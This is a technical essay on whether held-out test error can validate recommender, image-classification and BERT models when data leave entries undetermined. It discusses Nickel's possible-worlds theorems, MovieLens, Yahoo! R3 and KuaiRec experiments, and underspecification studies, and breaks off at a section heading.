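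Theorem 1 estimates how many users or items can escape this. In data from social systems, a few users typically contribute a great many ratings and most contribute few. Nickel describes this with a power law, in which the share of users with more than k ratings is u(k)·k^(−α). The exponent α sets how quickly the share falls, and u(k) is a correction that changes only slowly. A user with fewer than k ratings can't belong to the k-core. So among n users, the expected number V for whom test validity holds satisfies

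E[V] ≤ n · u(k) · k^(−α).

Nickel illustrates the theorem with Book Crossing, a dataset of book ratings. The fitted curve has α = 2.38 and a minimum of eight ratings per user, so the share of users with at least the required k ratings is (8/k)^2.38.

| Rank of the table | Users with enough ratings | Out of 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 58.8% | about 58,800 |
| 20 | 11.3% | about 11,300 |
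| 100 | 0.2% | about 245 |

These figures come from the curve, not from a count of actual users, and they are upper limits because a user with enough ratings can still fall outside the k-core. How much they matter depends on the rank of real preferences. The theorem would not exclude any users if eight factors were enough to describe everyone's taste in books.

### Do the possible worlds form a vector space?

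As stated, Lemma 1 can be right only if every observed entry is zero, because otherwise the possible worlds don't form a vector space. Doubling a table also doubles its observed entries, so a rating recorded as 4 becomes 8 and the new table no longer fits the data.

The proof by Liu and colleagues gives a slightly different result. If a table L₀ fits the data but its columns fail the isomeric condition, they show that there is a table Δ, not zero everywhere, that has a zero in every observed position and whose columns are combinations of the columns of L₀. The table L₀ + Δ then also fits the data, and its rank is no higher. If the rows fail the condition, the same argument works with rows and columns exchanged. The tables Δ do form a vector space, because adding or rescaling them leaves the zeros in place. The completions L₀ + Δ form an affine family, which is a shifted copy of that space.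 Nickel cites Liu and colleagues' Lemma 5.1 for the vector space, but that lemma shows that whether a table is isomeric depends only on the spaces spanned by its columns and rows.

Even an affine family may cover only part of the possible worlds. If we add a fifth user with no ratings to the four-by-four table, that user is outside the 1-core at rank one, so Lemma 1 applies. We can complete the table with t = 1 or with t = 5, giving the fifth user the same row as user 1 each time. In the average of these two completions, user 1 rates films 1 and 3 at 1 and 0.6, and user 3 rates them at 3 and 1. User 3's ratings are not a constant multiple of user 1's, so the average has rank two. An affine family contains the average of any two of its members, so the full set of rank-one worlds is not affine.

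For squared error, Lemma 2's conclusion still holds if we restrict the worlds to one of Liu and colleagues' affine families. All tables for which a model's mean squared error is below some limit lie within a fixed distance of the model, whether or not the model fits the data, so they can cover only a finite stretch of an infinite line. As we spread the possible worlds evenly over ever longer parts of the line, the share inside that stretch approaches zero. This argument also replaces the step in which Nickel projects a model onto the set of worlds. That step requires the set to contain every point between any two of its members, and the set of all rank-limited worlds may not.

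The repair doesn't work for every loss that Nickel lists. Log loss compares probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1, so it isn't defined for tables whose entries grow without limit.

The proof has another gap, because Lemma 1 allows worlds of any rank up to k, while the argument from the isomeric condition starts with a fitting table of rank exactly k. If the table has lower rank, we can change one unobserved entry by any amount and the rank rises by at most one, so the rank is still at most k. These changes also produce an infinite line of possible worlds.

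### Where does the probability of zero come from?

The earlier rank-two example shows the effect of the uniform distribution. The user's likings for action and romance add up to 4. Let a be the liking for action, which is also the user's real rating of a pure action film. A model that assumes a = 2 predicts 2 for that film, so its squared error is (a − 2)².

If a is equally likely to be any value within 10 of the model's value, the squared error is at most 1 in 10% of worlds. If the range is widened to within 1,000, the share falls to 0.1%. A uniform distribution over the infinite line doesn't exist, so Nickel takes the limit as the range grows, and the probability goes to zero. Most of the worlds that produce this limit contain ratings in the thousands or millions.

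Now suppose that ratings can't be negative and that the table also includes a pure romance film, which the user would rate 4 − a. Then a must lie between 0 and 4, and the squared error on the action film is at most 1 in half of the worlds. The data still don't determine the missing rating, but guessing the size of the error is no longer hopeless.

In the NeurIPS version, Nickel states the main results for worlds with unbounded outputs and extends them to bounded outputs in the supplement. Lemma 2's zero probability of a good estimate can't carry over unchanged, because if the loss always lies between 0 and 1, an estimate of 0.5 is within 0.5 of the true error in every world. For smaller margins, the probability can be high or low, depending on how the true errors are distributed across the worlds.

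Lemma 2 also places no condition on how the entries were sampled, so it applies even to a sparse table sampled uniformly at random. This doesn't contradict Hoeffding's bound, which requires a bounded loss and averages over draws of the test set, whereas the lemma holds the dataset fixed and averages over worlds.

### How much can one sparse row matter?

Lemma 2 applies whenever any row or column lies outside the k-core. One user with too few ratings makes the entire table test-invalid, even if the other 999,999 users have rated everything. This makes sense when ratings are unbounded, because that user's errors could be large enough to dominate any average.

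It makes much less sense with a bounded loss. In a table with 1,000 equally weighted users and a loss between 0 and 1, one user contributes at most 0.001 to a model's true error. If the data determine all the other users' ratings, the true error can vary by at most 0.001 between worlds. An estimate in the middle of that range is off by at most 0.0005, so the table is test-valid by Nickel's own definition for any margin of 0.0005 or more.

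Theorem 1 is more informative here because it counts users one by one. On the Book Crossing curve at rank 20, at least 88.7% of users have too few ratings, and with equal weights they make up at least that share of the target. That is enough to change a model's true error a great deal, but the theorem doesn't determine by how much. Those users' missing ratings might vary across the whole scale, or the limits of the scale and the ratings we have might confine them to a narrow range.

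The two-world argument needs only two worlds that fit the data and a model whose true error differs between them. It works for any loss and doesn't require a vector space, unbounded ratings or a probability distribution over worlds. Its conclusion is weaker than Lemma 2's because it shows only that the estimate must be wrong by a certain amount in at least one world, rather than in almost all of them. That amount can also be small. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the undetermined entries carry a share w of the target's weight, the model's true error can differ by at most w between two worlds, so the guaranteed mistake is at most w/2. Finding its size for a particular dataset requires constructing tables that fit the data and measuring how far apart they are.

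### Comparison with the no-free-lunch theorem

Nickel presents the result as a strengthening of the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s. That theorem concerns off-training-set error, Wolpert's term in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) for the error on cases that don't occur in the training data. The theorem assumes nothing about how those cases relate to the training data.

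If each label is either 0 or 1, two unobserved cases can be labelled in four ways. A model that predicts 1 for both is right twice under one labelling, right once under two, and wrong twice under the last, so its average error is one half. Any other pair of predictions gives the same counts, though for different labellings. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), any given level of error occurs in the same number of possible situations for every learning algorithm. If all situations are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that, averaged over all distributions, no classifier beats random guessing on unseen points.

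A common objection is that this average is taken over worlds in which learning is hopeless. If every labelling is equally likely, each unobserved label is an independent coin toss, so even a million observed 1s would not make the next label more likely to be a 1. Few people believe the world is like this, and in Wolpert's own account, an algorithm's success depends on how well it is aligned with the real world. Nickel avoids the objection by assuming low rank, which lets observed ratings carry information about unobserved ones. The result still relies on a uniform distribution, but only over the worlds that satisfy this assumption.

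The two theorems also rule out different things. Wolpert's is that no algorithm predicts unseen labels better than any other on average, while Nickel's is that we can't estimate how good the predictions are. Sometimes only one of these is impossible, as in Kanade and colleagues' half-empty table of comedy fans and horror fans, where every recorded rating is 1. Suppose each missing rating is either 1 or −1, and a model predicts 1 everywhere.

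If all ways of filling the gaps are equally likely, the model will be wrong on about half of the missing entries, or a quarter of the table. With 10,000 missing entries, its true error lies between 0.245 and 0.255 for about 95% of the ways of filling them. We can therefore estimate the true error accurately, even though we can't learn to predict the missing ratings. If we assume rank one instead, the missing ratings are either all 1 or all −1. The true error is 0 or 0.5, so an estimate of 0.25 is wrong by 0.25 in both cases. A single rating of a horror film by a comedy fan would determine every missing entry. Without one, the rank-one assumption makes the true error much harder to estimate, even though it also makes the ratings learnable.

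## How far apart are the models that fit a real benchmark?

Nickel measured this on MovieLens 100k by constructing 100 tables that reproduce its 100,000 ratings but differ in the blank entries. Each has rank 50, or very nearly, and keeps every entry within the rating scale. In a table of rank 50, each film's column is a weighted mix of 50 patterns, where a pattern assigns a number to every user. The algorithm fits one such table to the ratings, keeps its 50 patterns, and then varies the weights to find other tables. Each new table must match the ratings, stay close to a mix of the 50 patterns, and lie as far as possible from all the earlier tables. The tables fit the ratings with an error below 10⁻³ and satisfy the rank constraint with an error below 10⁻².

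To compare two tables f and g at an unobserved entry, Nickel divides the gap between them by the width of the scale:

normalised difference = | f(entry) − g(entry) | / (highest value − lowest value).

On a scale from 1 to 5 stars, a difference of 25% is one star. For half of the unobserved entries, the largest difference across the tables exceeds 77%, or about three stars. The largest difference can come from a different pair of tables for each entry, so no single pair has to be that far apart everywhere. The median difference between two tables ranges from 23% to 49% across pairs, or roughly one to two stars.

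By the two-world argument, these figures imply a limit on how accurately we can estimate the true error. For a pair at 49%, the average difference over all unobserved entries would be 24.5% of the scale, or 0.98 stars, even if the other half of those entries agreed perfectly. About 94% of the table is unobserved, so the average difference over the whole table is at least 0.92 stars. If one of these tables is the model and either could be the truth, any estimate of the model's mean absolute error is off by at least 0.46 stars in one of the two cases. For a pair at 23%, the corresponding minimum is about 0.22 stars.

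Most of this disagreement must come from films with few ratings, because the search keeps the same 50 patterns. A film with 50 or more ratings gives at least 50 equations for its 50 weights, which is normally enough to determine them. The median film in MovieLens 100k has only 27 ratings, so its weights have at least 23 degrees of freedom left. Nickel notes that other sets of patterns may also fit the ratings, and that including them could only increase the differences.

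Nickel repeated the search on Cora, a benchmark for predicting links in a network of scientific papers and their citations, and found that the average difference between tables followed much the same pattern as on MovieLens.

### A search that looks for disagreement

A table of this size has 128,750 free parameters at rank 50, which is 28,750 more than there are ratings, so we would expect many tables of that rank to fit. But we can't work out from this count how far apart those tables will be. The limits of the rating scale could have confined the missing entries to a narrow range, but the experiment rules this out for rank 50.

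The algorithm rewards disagreement, so its tables show how much two recommenders can differ while fitting the ratings. They provide little evidence that two recommenders trained in the usual way would differ by two stars on a typical film.

Such a close fit also reproduces the noise in the ratings. Someone who gives a film 4 stars today might give it 3 next month, and practitioners usually accept a looser fit to get a simpler model. At rank 10, a table normally has too few free parameters to match 100,000 noisy ratings exactly, so there would be no possible worlds in Nickel's strict sense. We would instead have to measure how much tables that fit about equally well differ from each other. Lowering the rank shrinks the set of such tables, but allowing for noise enlarges it, and we can't tell from the experiment at rank 50 which effect is larger.

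Whether 50 factors are too many depends partly on the amount of data. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) trained models on about 31.7 million MovieLens ratings and tested them on judgments that 51 users gave separately. They scored the models with NDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when wanted films are nearer the top of a model's list. BiasedSVD, a factor model, scored 0.323 with 64 factors and 0.277 with 32. So dozens of factors can help when there are millions of ratings, although the comparison included only these two sizes of that model.

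With 100,000 ratings, the number of factors that predicts best may be much smaller. That number need not match the number behind people's real tastes, because a model with too few factors can predict better than one with the right number when there are too few ratings to estimate them all.

### Technicians and homemakers

Nickel also used the occupations recorded in the MovieLens data to check which groups of users meet the k-core condition. At rank 60, 67% of technicians belong to a large enough core, but only 14% of homemakers do. A good average test error for a rank-60 model would therefore be weaker evidence of accurate predictions for a typical homemaker than for a typical technician.

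The percentages represent only 18 of the 27 technicians in MovieLens 100k and 1 of the 7 homemakers. A second homemaker in the core would have doubled the lower figure. The comparison is correct for this dataset, but it doesn't support a claim about homemakers in general.

The mechanism behind it is more convincing than the example. Groups whose members rate fewer films will have fewer members in the core, and their ratings also have little effect on the average test error. Nickel assumes that tastes are equally complex in every group. If one group's preferences needed only 20 factors, its members would need fewer ratings. The 67% is only an upper limit, since users inside the core can still have undetermined ratings.

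### Training the same model ten times

A more ordinary source of disagreement is the random numbers that training starts from. Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, trained three widely used factor models ten times each, with the same data and settings but different starting values for the factors. They compared the ten items each run recommended to each user, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no items in common.

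| Dataset | Entries observed | BPR-MF | Funk-MF | P-MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (films) | 2.51% | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Last.fm (musicians) | 0.81% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Pinterest (images) | 0.16% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| CiteULike (papers) | 0.14% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| BookCrossing (books) | 0.06% | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Two lists of ten with s items in common have an index of s/(20 − s). At 0.60, the lists share seven or eight films. At 0.05, they share about one book.

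Gabbolini and colleagues trace the differences to items and users with few interactions. Training adjusts an item's factors only when it processes an interaction with that item, so the factors of a rarely chosen book stay close to their random starting values. In all five datasets, popular items had much more stable factors than unpopular ones. Nickel's search exploits the same freedom deliberately, but here it appears without a search.

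The experiment doesn't show how large the disagreement is in stars. With 33,925 books to choose from, a tiny change in predicted scores can replace most of a list of ten. Gabbolini and colleagues also report accuracy for each method rather than for each run, so we can't tell how close the ten runs' test scores were.

Adding an assumption can make runs agree, but it doesn't always make them more accurate. Gabbolini and colleagues modified the three methods so that similar items and similar users share information. For BPR-MF on MovieLens 1M, this raised the index from 0.78 to 0.95. But on the less popular films alone, the share of held-out films that appeared in the top ten fell from 5.1% to 3.9%. The modified methods did at least as well as the originals on almost 90% of the accuracy measures, but this exception shows that runs can agree more because of the added assumption than because of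 the data.

The models disagree less in some comparisons. In *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty*, Schmidt and Hahn (2020) varied two settings of a recommender and compared which items the resulting models made available to users. Most pairs of models gave very similar results, but some differed significantly. This comparison does not show how much the predicted ratings differed.

### Asking listeners about random songs

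Models that agree can all be wrong, and checking this requires ratings that the system would not have collected by itself. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports such ratings from 35,786 listeners of LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, collected between 22 August and 12 September 2006. Each listener was given ten songs to rate, drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000, and could play a thirty-second clip of each song first. The 1,000 songs were a random sample of those with at least 500 existing ratings, so the results don't extend to obscure music.

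Researchers usually call the resulting public dataset Yahoo! R3. It has about 300,000 ratings that 15,400 users chose to give on the site, and 54,000 ratings of random songs by 5,400 of those users. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (Mao, Wong and Chen, 2018) used the pattern of missing ratings to estimate each entry's chance of being observed. The highest estimated chance was about 24,000 times the lowest.

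The random songs received far fewer ratings of four or five stars than the songs people had chosen to rate. This difference seems to come mainly from which songs people rated, rather than from listeners being harsher in a survey. Marlin and colleagues found about 1,700 cases in which the same person had rated the same song in both settings, and these pairs of ratings agreed well.

Listeners partly confirmed this. About 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

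Marlin and colleagues combined the random and self-selected ratings of 400 participants and estimated that a song a listener would give five stars had a 22.5% chance of being rated on the site, compared with 1.4% for a song they would give one star. From the answers above, we would expect plenty of one-star ratings, but the two findings are compatible if people seldom heard songs they hated. LaunchCast let users steer their station towards music they liked, so a song could lack a rating because the system never played it, even if the listener would have been willing to give it one star.

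To test how much this matters for prediction, Marlin and colleagues trained models on about 218,000 self-selected ratings by 10,000 users and tested them on 50,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs by 5,000 of those users. The basic model groups listeners with similar tastes and assumes that a rating's absence carries no information. Its best mean absolute error was 1.21 stars. A second version included the estimated chance that a rating of a given value would be observed, and its best error was 0.71 stars.

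The basic model did slightly worse on the random songs as the number of groups increased, even though it fitted the training ratings more closely. A researcher who judged the models by their fit to the self-selected ratings would have chosen one of the larger versions, but the version with a single group did best on the random songs. The experiment had no separate test set of self-selected ratings, so this comparison uses training error and doesn't establish how misleading an ordinary held-out test would have been.

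The large improvement also depended on outside information. Marlin and colleagues had estimated the chances that a rating would be observed from the random ratings of the 400 participants, whom they excluded from the prediction experiment. When the algorithm learned these chances during training, starting from the same estimates, its predictions still beat the basic model's but were much less accurate than when the estimates were held fixed. The algorithm tended towards a solution where almost every missing rating was a 2. The self-selected ratings evidently didn't contain enough information to rule that out.

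Test error can be lower on ratings of randomly chosen songs than on self-selected ratings. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) trains and tests several methods separately on the two parts of the Yahoo! data, holding out 20% of each part for testing. All methods had a lower average error on the random part, although it had far fewer ratings to learn from. A likely reason is that the random songs mostly received low ratings, which makes them easier to predict. But each part had its own trained models, so the comparison doesn't show how a model trained on self-selected ratings performs on random songs. Measuring the gap between test error and true error requires testing the same fitted model on both kinds of ratings.

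### How much can a small random sample reveal?

Coat, a smaller dataset of the same kind, has ratings of 300 coats by 290 people. Each person rated 24 coats of their own choice and 16 that the researchers picked at random, which gives 6,960 self-selected ratings and 4,640 random ones.

*KuaiRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argues that the random parts of both datasets are still too sparse for reliable evaluation. Whether this is a problem depends on what we want to estimate. The random ratings cover only 1% of the Yahoo! table and about 5% of the Coat table, but they give a good estimate of average error for a model fixed in advance. If the loss is scaled from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's bound puts the average loss on Yahoo!'s 54,000 random ratings within about 0.006 of the average over all 5,400 users and 1,000 songs, with 95% confidence. For Coat's 4,640 ratings, the margin is about 0.02.

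Testing recommendations requires more ratings. Suppose a model picks the ten songs out of 1,000 that it predicts a listener will like best, and the listener has rated ten songs chosen at random. For about nine listeners in ten, none of the rated songs will be among the model's picks, so we can't use their ratings to check the picks. A nearly complete table of ratings avoids this problem.

### A table with almost no gaps

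Gao and colleagues collected such a table from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. They chose 1,411 users and 3,327 videos for which the table was already as full as possible, then spent 15 days inserting the missing videos into these users' feeds. This brought the table to 99.6% full, with 4,676,570 entries. The rest are missing because some users had blocked certain creators. A second table, with 7,176 users and 10,728 videos, is 16.3% full and serves as training data. It includes the same 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, but none of the entries in the first table.

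The values in these tables are watch time divided by video length, not ratings, so 2.0 means that the user spent twice the video's length on it. Gao and colleagues treat values above 2.0 as a sign that the user liked the video. They acknowledge that their selection method favours popular videos. They also compared the dense table with the app as a whole on six features each of users and videos, such as age and location, and found no statistically significant difference.

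With a complete table, researchers can hide entries and see how the test results change. Gao and colleagues did this with eight recommenders. Each could suggest videos for up to 15 rounds, and some could also ask about a user's interests. Simulated users answered from the table. The researchers revealed between 10% and 90% of the entries, which they either chose uniformly at random or selected in a way that favoured well-liked videos or popular ones.

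In the simpler version of the test, each conversation had one video as its goal. When the revealed entries were a uniform random sample, the eight methods ranked the same at every density, as we would expect from an average over random cases. When the sample favoured well-liked videos, a method that always suggested the most liked videos looked good at low densities and worse as more entries were revealed. The same happened to a method that always suggested popular videos when the sample favoured popular ones. In each case, the sample contained too many of the videos for which the method's rule worked.

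The more realistic version accepted any of the videos a user liked, and the ranking changed with density even under uniform sampling. This doesn't contradict Hoeffding's bound, because the score is no longer an average of separate losses on single entries. The simulated user behaves differently with a random 10% of the entries than with all of them. When only a few of a user's liked videos are revealed, the simulated user rejects most questions about interests. When more are revealed, the simulated user says yes more often, and methods that ask many questions rank higher.

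Gao and colleagues also tried filling the hidden entries with predictions before running the test. This removed only part of the inconsistency.

### Do ordinary tests pick the right model?

Parajuli and colleagues made the largest comparison of sparse and dense test data, using MovieLens and KuaiRec. They trained 45 models with various settings, which gave 97 configurations on MovieLens and 123 on KuaiRec. They ranked the configurations once with ordinary held-out data and once with the denser data. They also repeated the ordinary test in 27 versions that differed in list length, the films or videos that could be recommended, and the definition of a good recommendation.

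They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. If we ignore ties, this is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. A τ of 0.4 means the two tests agree on 70% of pairs.

On MovieLens, the highest τ in any comparison was 0.43 (agreement on about 71% of pairs), for lists of 100 films. For lists of ten, where the goal was to recommend films that users were very interested in watching, the best version of the ordinary test reached only 0.29. Several fsSLIM models ranked near the top on both the ordinary test and the dense judgments for these short lists, so the ordinary test was somewhat informative. But BiasedSVD with 64 factors, the best model on those dense judgments, ranked no higher than 23rd in any version of the ordinary test, so researchers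 relying on that test would have discarded it.

The MovieLens judgments are a weaker reference than a complete table. The 51 participants judged films that several recommendation algorithms had selected, and reported how much they wanted to see each film, which may differ from how they would rate it after watching it. Parajuli and colleagues suspect that this selection and the filtering of the data favoured popular films in both tests, which could have made the rankings look too similar.

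On KuaiRec, every version of the ordinary test correlated negatively with the test on the nearly complete table, from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, the two tests agreed on the order of only about a fifth of the pairs of models, fewer than the half expected by chance. The five best models on the nearly complete table ranked between 17th and 28th in the ordinary test, even when we take each model's best rank across the versions.

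Biased selection of entries is probably not the only cause. An ordinary test of recommendation lists counts a recommended video as a failure if the user has no recorded reaction to it, even if the user would have loved it. An average loss on held-out ratings leaves such missing entries out. KuaiRec makes this problem worse because its creators removed the dense table's entries from the larger table. A model that recommends one of the dense table's 3,327 videos to one of its 1,411 users therefore can't score a hit in the ordinary test, although the dense test uses exactly these pairs.

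Parajuli and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as treating watching times as ratings and the lack of a usable time order in the data, but they did not test them separately. Personalised ranking also added little on the dense KuaiRec data. A model that combines only each user's average with each video's average, and therefore ranks the videos in the same order for everyone, scored 0.654 for lists of ten, compared with 0.672 for the best model. The ordinary test that agreed best with the dense data on another measure could not have detected this small difference, because both models scored 0.0 on it to three decimal places or fewer.

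## Does the same problem arise with neural networks and language models?

Researchers can look for the same problem in a neural network that recognises photographs, even though it has no table of blanks to count, by training it twice from different random numbers. The two copies often reach almost the same test error but behave differently on other kinds of cases. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than independent equations, which is also what we have when a user has given too few ratings.

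The Rashomon set is a related idea that leaves the training procedure out. It contains every model of a given kind whose error on a dataset is within a small tolerance ε of the best. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, define it as

Rashomon set = { h in H : error(h) ≤ error(best model in H) + ε },

where H is the class of models under consideration, such as all scoring rules with whole-number weights. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Nickel's possible worlds resemble such a set, but each must match every observed entry, because one of them is the real table. The models in a Rashomon set usually get some of the recorded cases wrong, and none of them has to be true.

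Predictive multiplicity is disagreement about individual cases between models that fit equally well. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) mention in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* that researchers have found it in credit scoring, criminal sentencing and medical diagnosis. It matters a great deal to the people concerned, but it need not make test error misleading. Suppose there are two labels, and two models each misclassify 10% of cases but never the same ones. The models disagree about 20% of cases, yet if the test cases come from the target distribution, each has a true error of 10% and Hoeffding's bound applies to both. Test error misleads when the target includes cases that the test set lacks and a model's average error on those cases differs from its test error.

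Disagreement within a single distribution is also easier to repair. If two models give clearly different predictions for a group of cases, at least one predicts badly there, and labelled cases from the group can show which. Haghighat and colleagues use this in a procedure that repeatedly takes the two models that disagree most, finds which does worse on the disputed cases, and shifts that model's predictions. Disagreement often fell close to zero while accuracy stayed competitive. The procedure needs labelled cases from the disputed group, so it couldn't have helped with the comedy fans who had never rated a horror film.

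### Fifty copies of one image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The researchers also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network. These all started from the same network, already trained on a much bigger image collection, and differed only in the random choices of the final training stage.

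They then gave both groups stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary held-out test doesn't cover. One, ImageNet-C, uses the ImageNet test photographs with artificial damage, here at its highest intensity. Another, ObjectNet, uses new photographs of familiar kinds of objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

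| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 score almost the same on undamaged images, but on pixelated ones their scores typically differ from the average by two or three percentage points. Choosing the copy with the best ImageNet score would not reliably have picked one that does well on damaged images, because every 95% confidence interval for the correlation between that score and a score on damaged images included zero. With only 50 copies, though, a weak correlation could have gone unnoticed.

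The table also shows a much larger effect that the seed doesn't explain. Pixelation cut ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 points, and anyone who relied on the ImageNet score would have been badly wrong about pixelated images whichever copy they used. Underspecification explains only the spread among copies around the new average.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with cases where the wrong model has the lower test error. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, so on images from the same clinics a classifier that uses them can beat one that ignores them, but new patients' images won't have the marks. In an underspecified problem, a model that would work in practice has the same test error as one that wouldn't, and arbitrary details of training determine which one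 we get. D'Amour and colleagues attribute this to a lack of positivity, another name for overlap.

Retraining a model with new seeds reveals only part of the ambiguity. The copies may all share a defect, and retraining does not search for the largest disagreement, unlike Nickel's search on MovieLens.

In the ImageNet experiment, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test images, even though their accuracies were nearly identical. The accuracy figures can both be correct, because they measure average error rather than disagreement on individual images. The two copies disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of objects.

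### Retinas and skin

The medical experiments used networks designed for real clinics. One was built to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of this network that differed only in the random starting values of the last training stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and they also tested the copies on photographs from a fifth.

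The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was likely because the new camera had only 287 test images, while the standard set had 3,712. The researchers allowed for this and found that the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 0.007. They also compared the probabilities of disease that two of the copies gave with how often the disease was present. The two copies were similarly reliable for the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the fifth.

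The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues took ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, trained from different random seeds and similar in overall accuracy, and checked whether their accuracy varied more within particular skin types than chance would explain. For type IV, about a fifth of the test images, variation at least as large as they observed would occur by chance with probability 0.03. For the other three types they examined, the probability was between 0.29 and 0.54. If the seed made no difference to accuracy on any skin type, four independent checks would still produce at least one value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. They describe these results as exploratory.

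### A hundred copies of BERT

The widest gap comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on one task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. On held-out MNLI pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

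They then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset that checks whether a model has learned the relevant grammar. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the copies. A model that assumes sentences with the same words imply each other would get all of these pairs wrong, but it could still do well on MNLI if few of its pairs expose the mistake.

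Later work suggests that the copies had learned different rules. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did relatively well on HANS pairs with shared words used syntax, while the others treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. The two groups also occupy separate basins of the training loss, meaning that the loss rises if we gradually change the parameters of a model in one group into those of a model in the other.

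The range from 0% to 66% on HANS is far too wide to come from the choice of test examples, but smaller differences between copies can arise that way. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. Among copies of the smaller model, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of the true error was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Differences in true error therefore accounted for about 7% of the variance in test error among the smaller models and about 86% among the larger ones.

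ResNet-50 and BERT are old by 2026 standards, and newer models may well avoid these particular mistakes. BiT already lost much less accuracy on damaged images than ResNet-50. But its copies still varied about twenty times as much on images with altered contrast as on ordinary ones, so a stronger model can retain the ambiguity. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, fine-tuned large language models to classify rows of tabular data. They used disagreement among similarly accurate models to decide which predictions a person should check. Far fewer wrong predictions went unreviewed than with a single model, and reviewers had moderately more cases to check. This is evidence about individual predictions in newer models, not about the gap between test error and true error.

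Most of these experiments repeat only the last stage of training, because repeating all of it takes a lot of compute. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times. They found that the seed used in pretraining also affected results on stress tests like HANS. Experiments that start every copy from the same pretrained model don't measure this source of variation.

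### When does one method beat another?

Variation between seeds affects what a benchmark can establish about a training method, even when the data distribution does not change. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) examines claims in medical imaging that a new method beats an old one. It builds on an earlier estimate that 86% of papers on image classification make such claims when there is more than a 5% probability that the old method is actually better. The estimate was 53% for papers on segmentation, where the task is to outline an organ or tumour.

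The earlier calculation considered only the uncertainty due to a limited number of test cases. Sanchez and colleagues add the variation between seeds. If the two methods' scores have standard deviations δ_A and δ_B across seeds, the uncertainty in the gap for segmentation becomes

total variance = variance from the test set + δ_A² + δ_B².

They take both standard deviations to be one percentage point, a middling value from earlier studies. With an unlimited test set, the first term disappears, but the square root of the sum of the other two is still 1.4 points. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, a gap must be at least 1.645 × 1.4, or about 2.3 points, to bring the chance of a reversed order below 5%. With test sets of realistic size, the gap must be more than three points in their simulations. For classification with fewer than 300 test cases, even a six-point gap leaves more than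 a 5% chance of a false claim.

These thresholds may be too strict. The earlier studies measured the variation between seeds on test sets of only 16 to 188 cases, and the experiments with the smaller BERT show how much of such variation can come from the test set itself. If so, the formula counts some of the test-set noise twice. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be too high for large test sets.

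The evidence needed also depends on whether the claim is about a training method or a trained model. A hospital choosing between two trained networks can use a large test set from its own patients to establish which is better for such patients, without knowing what other random seeds would have produced. But a researcher who recommends a training method to other hospitals needs to know how results vary with the seed, because those hospitals will train their own networks.

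### Risk scores that mostly agree
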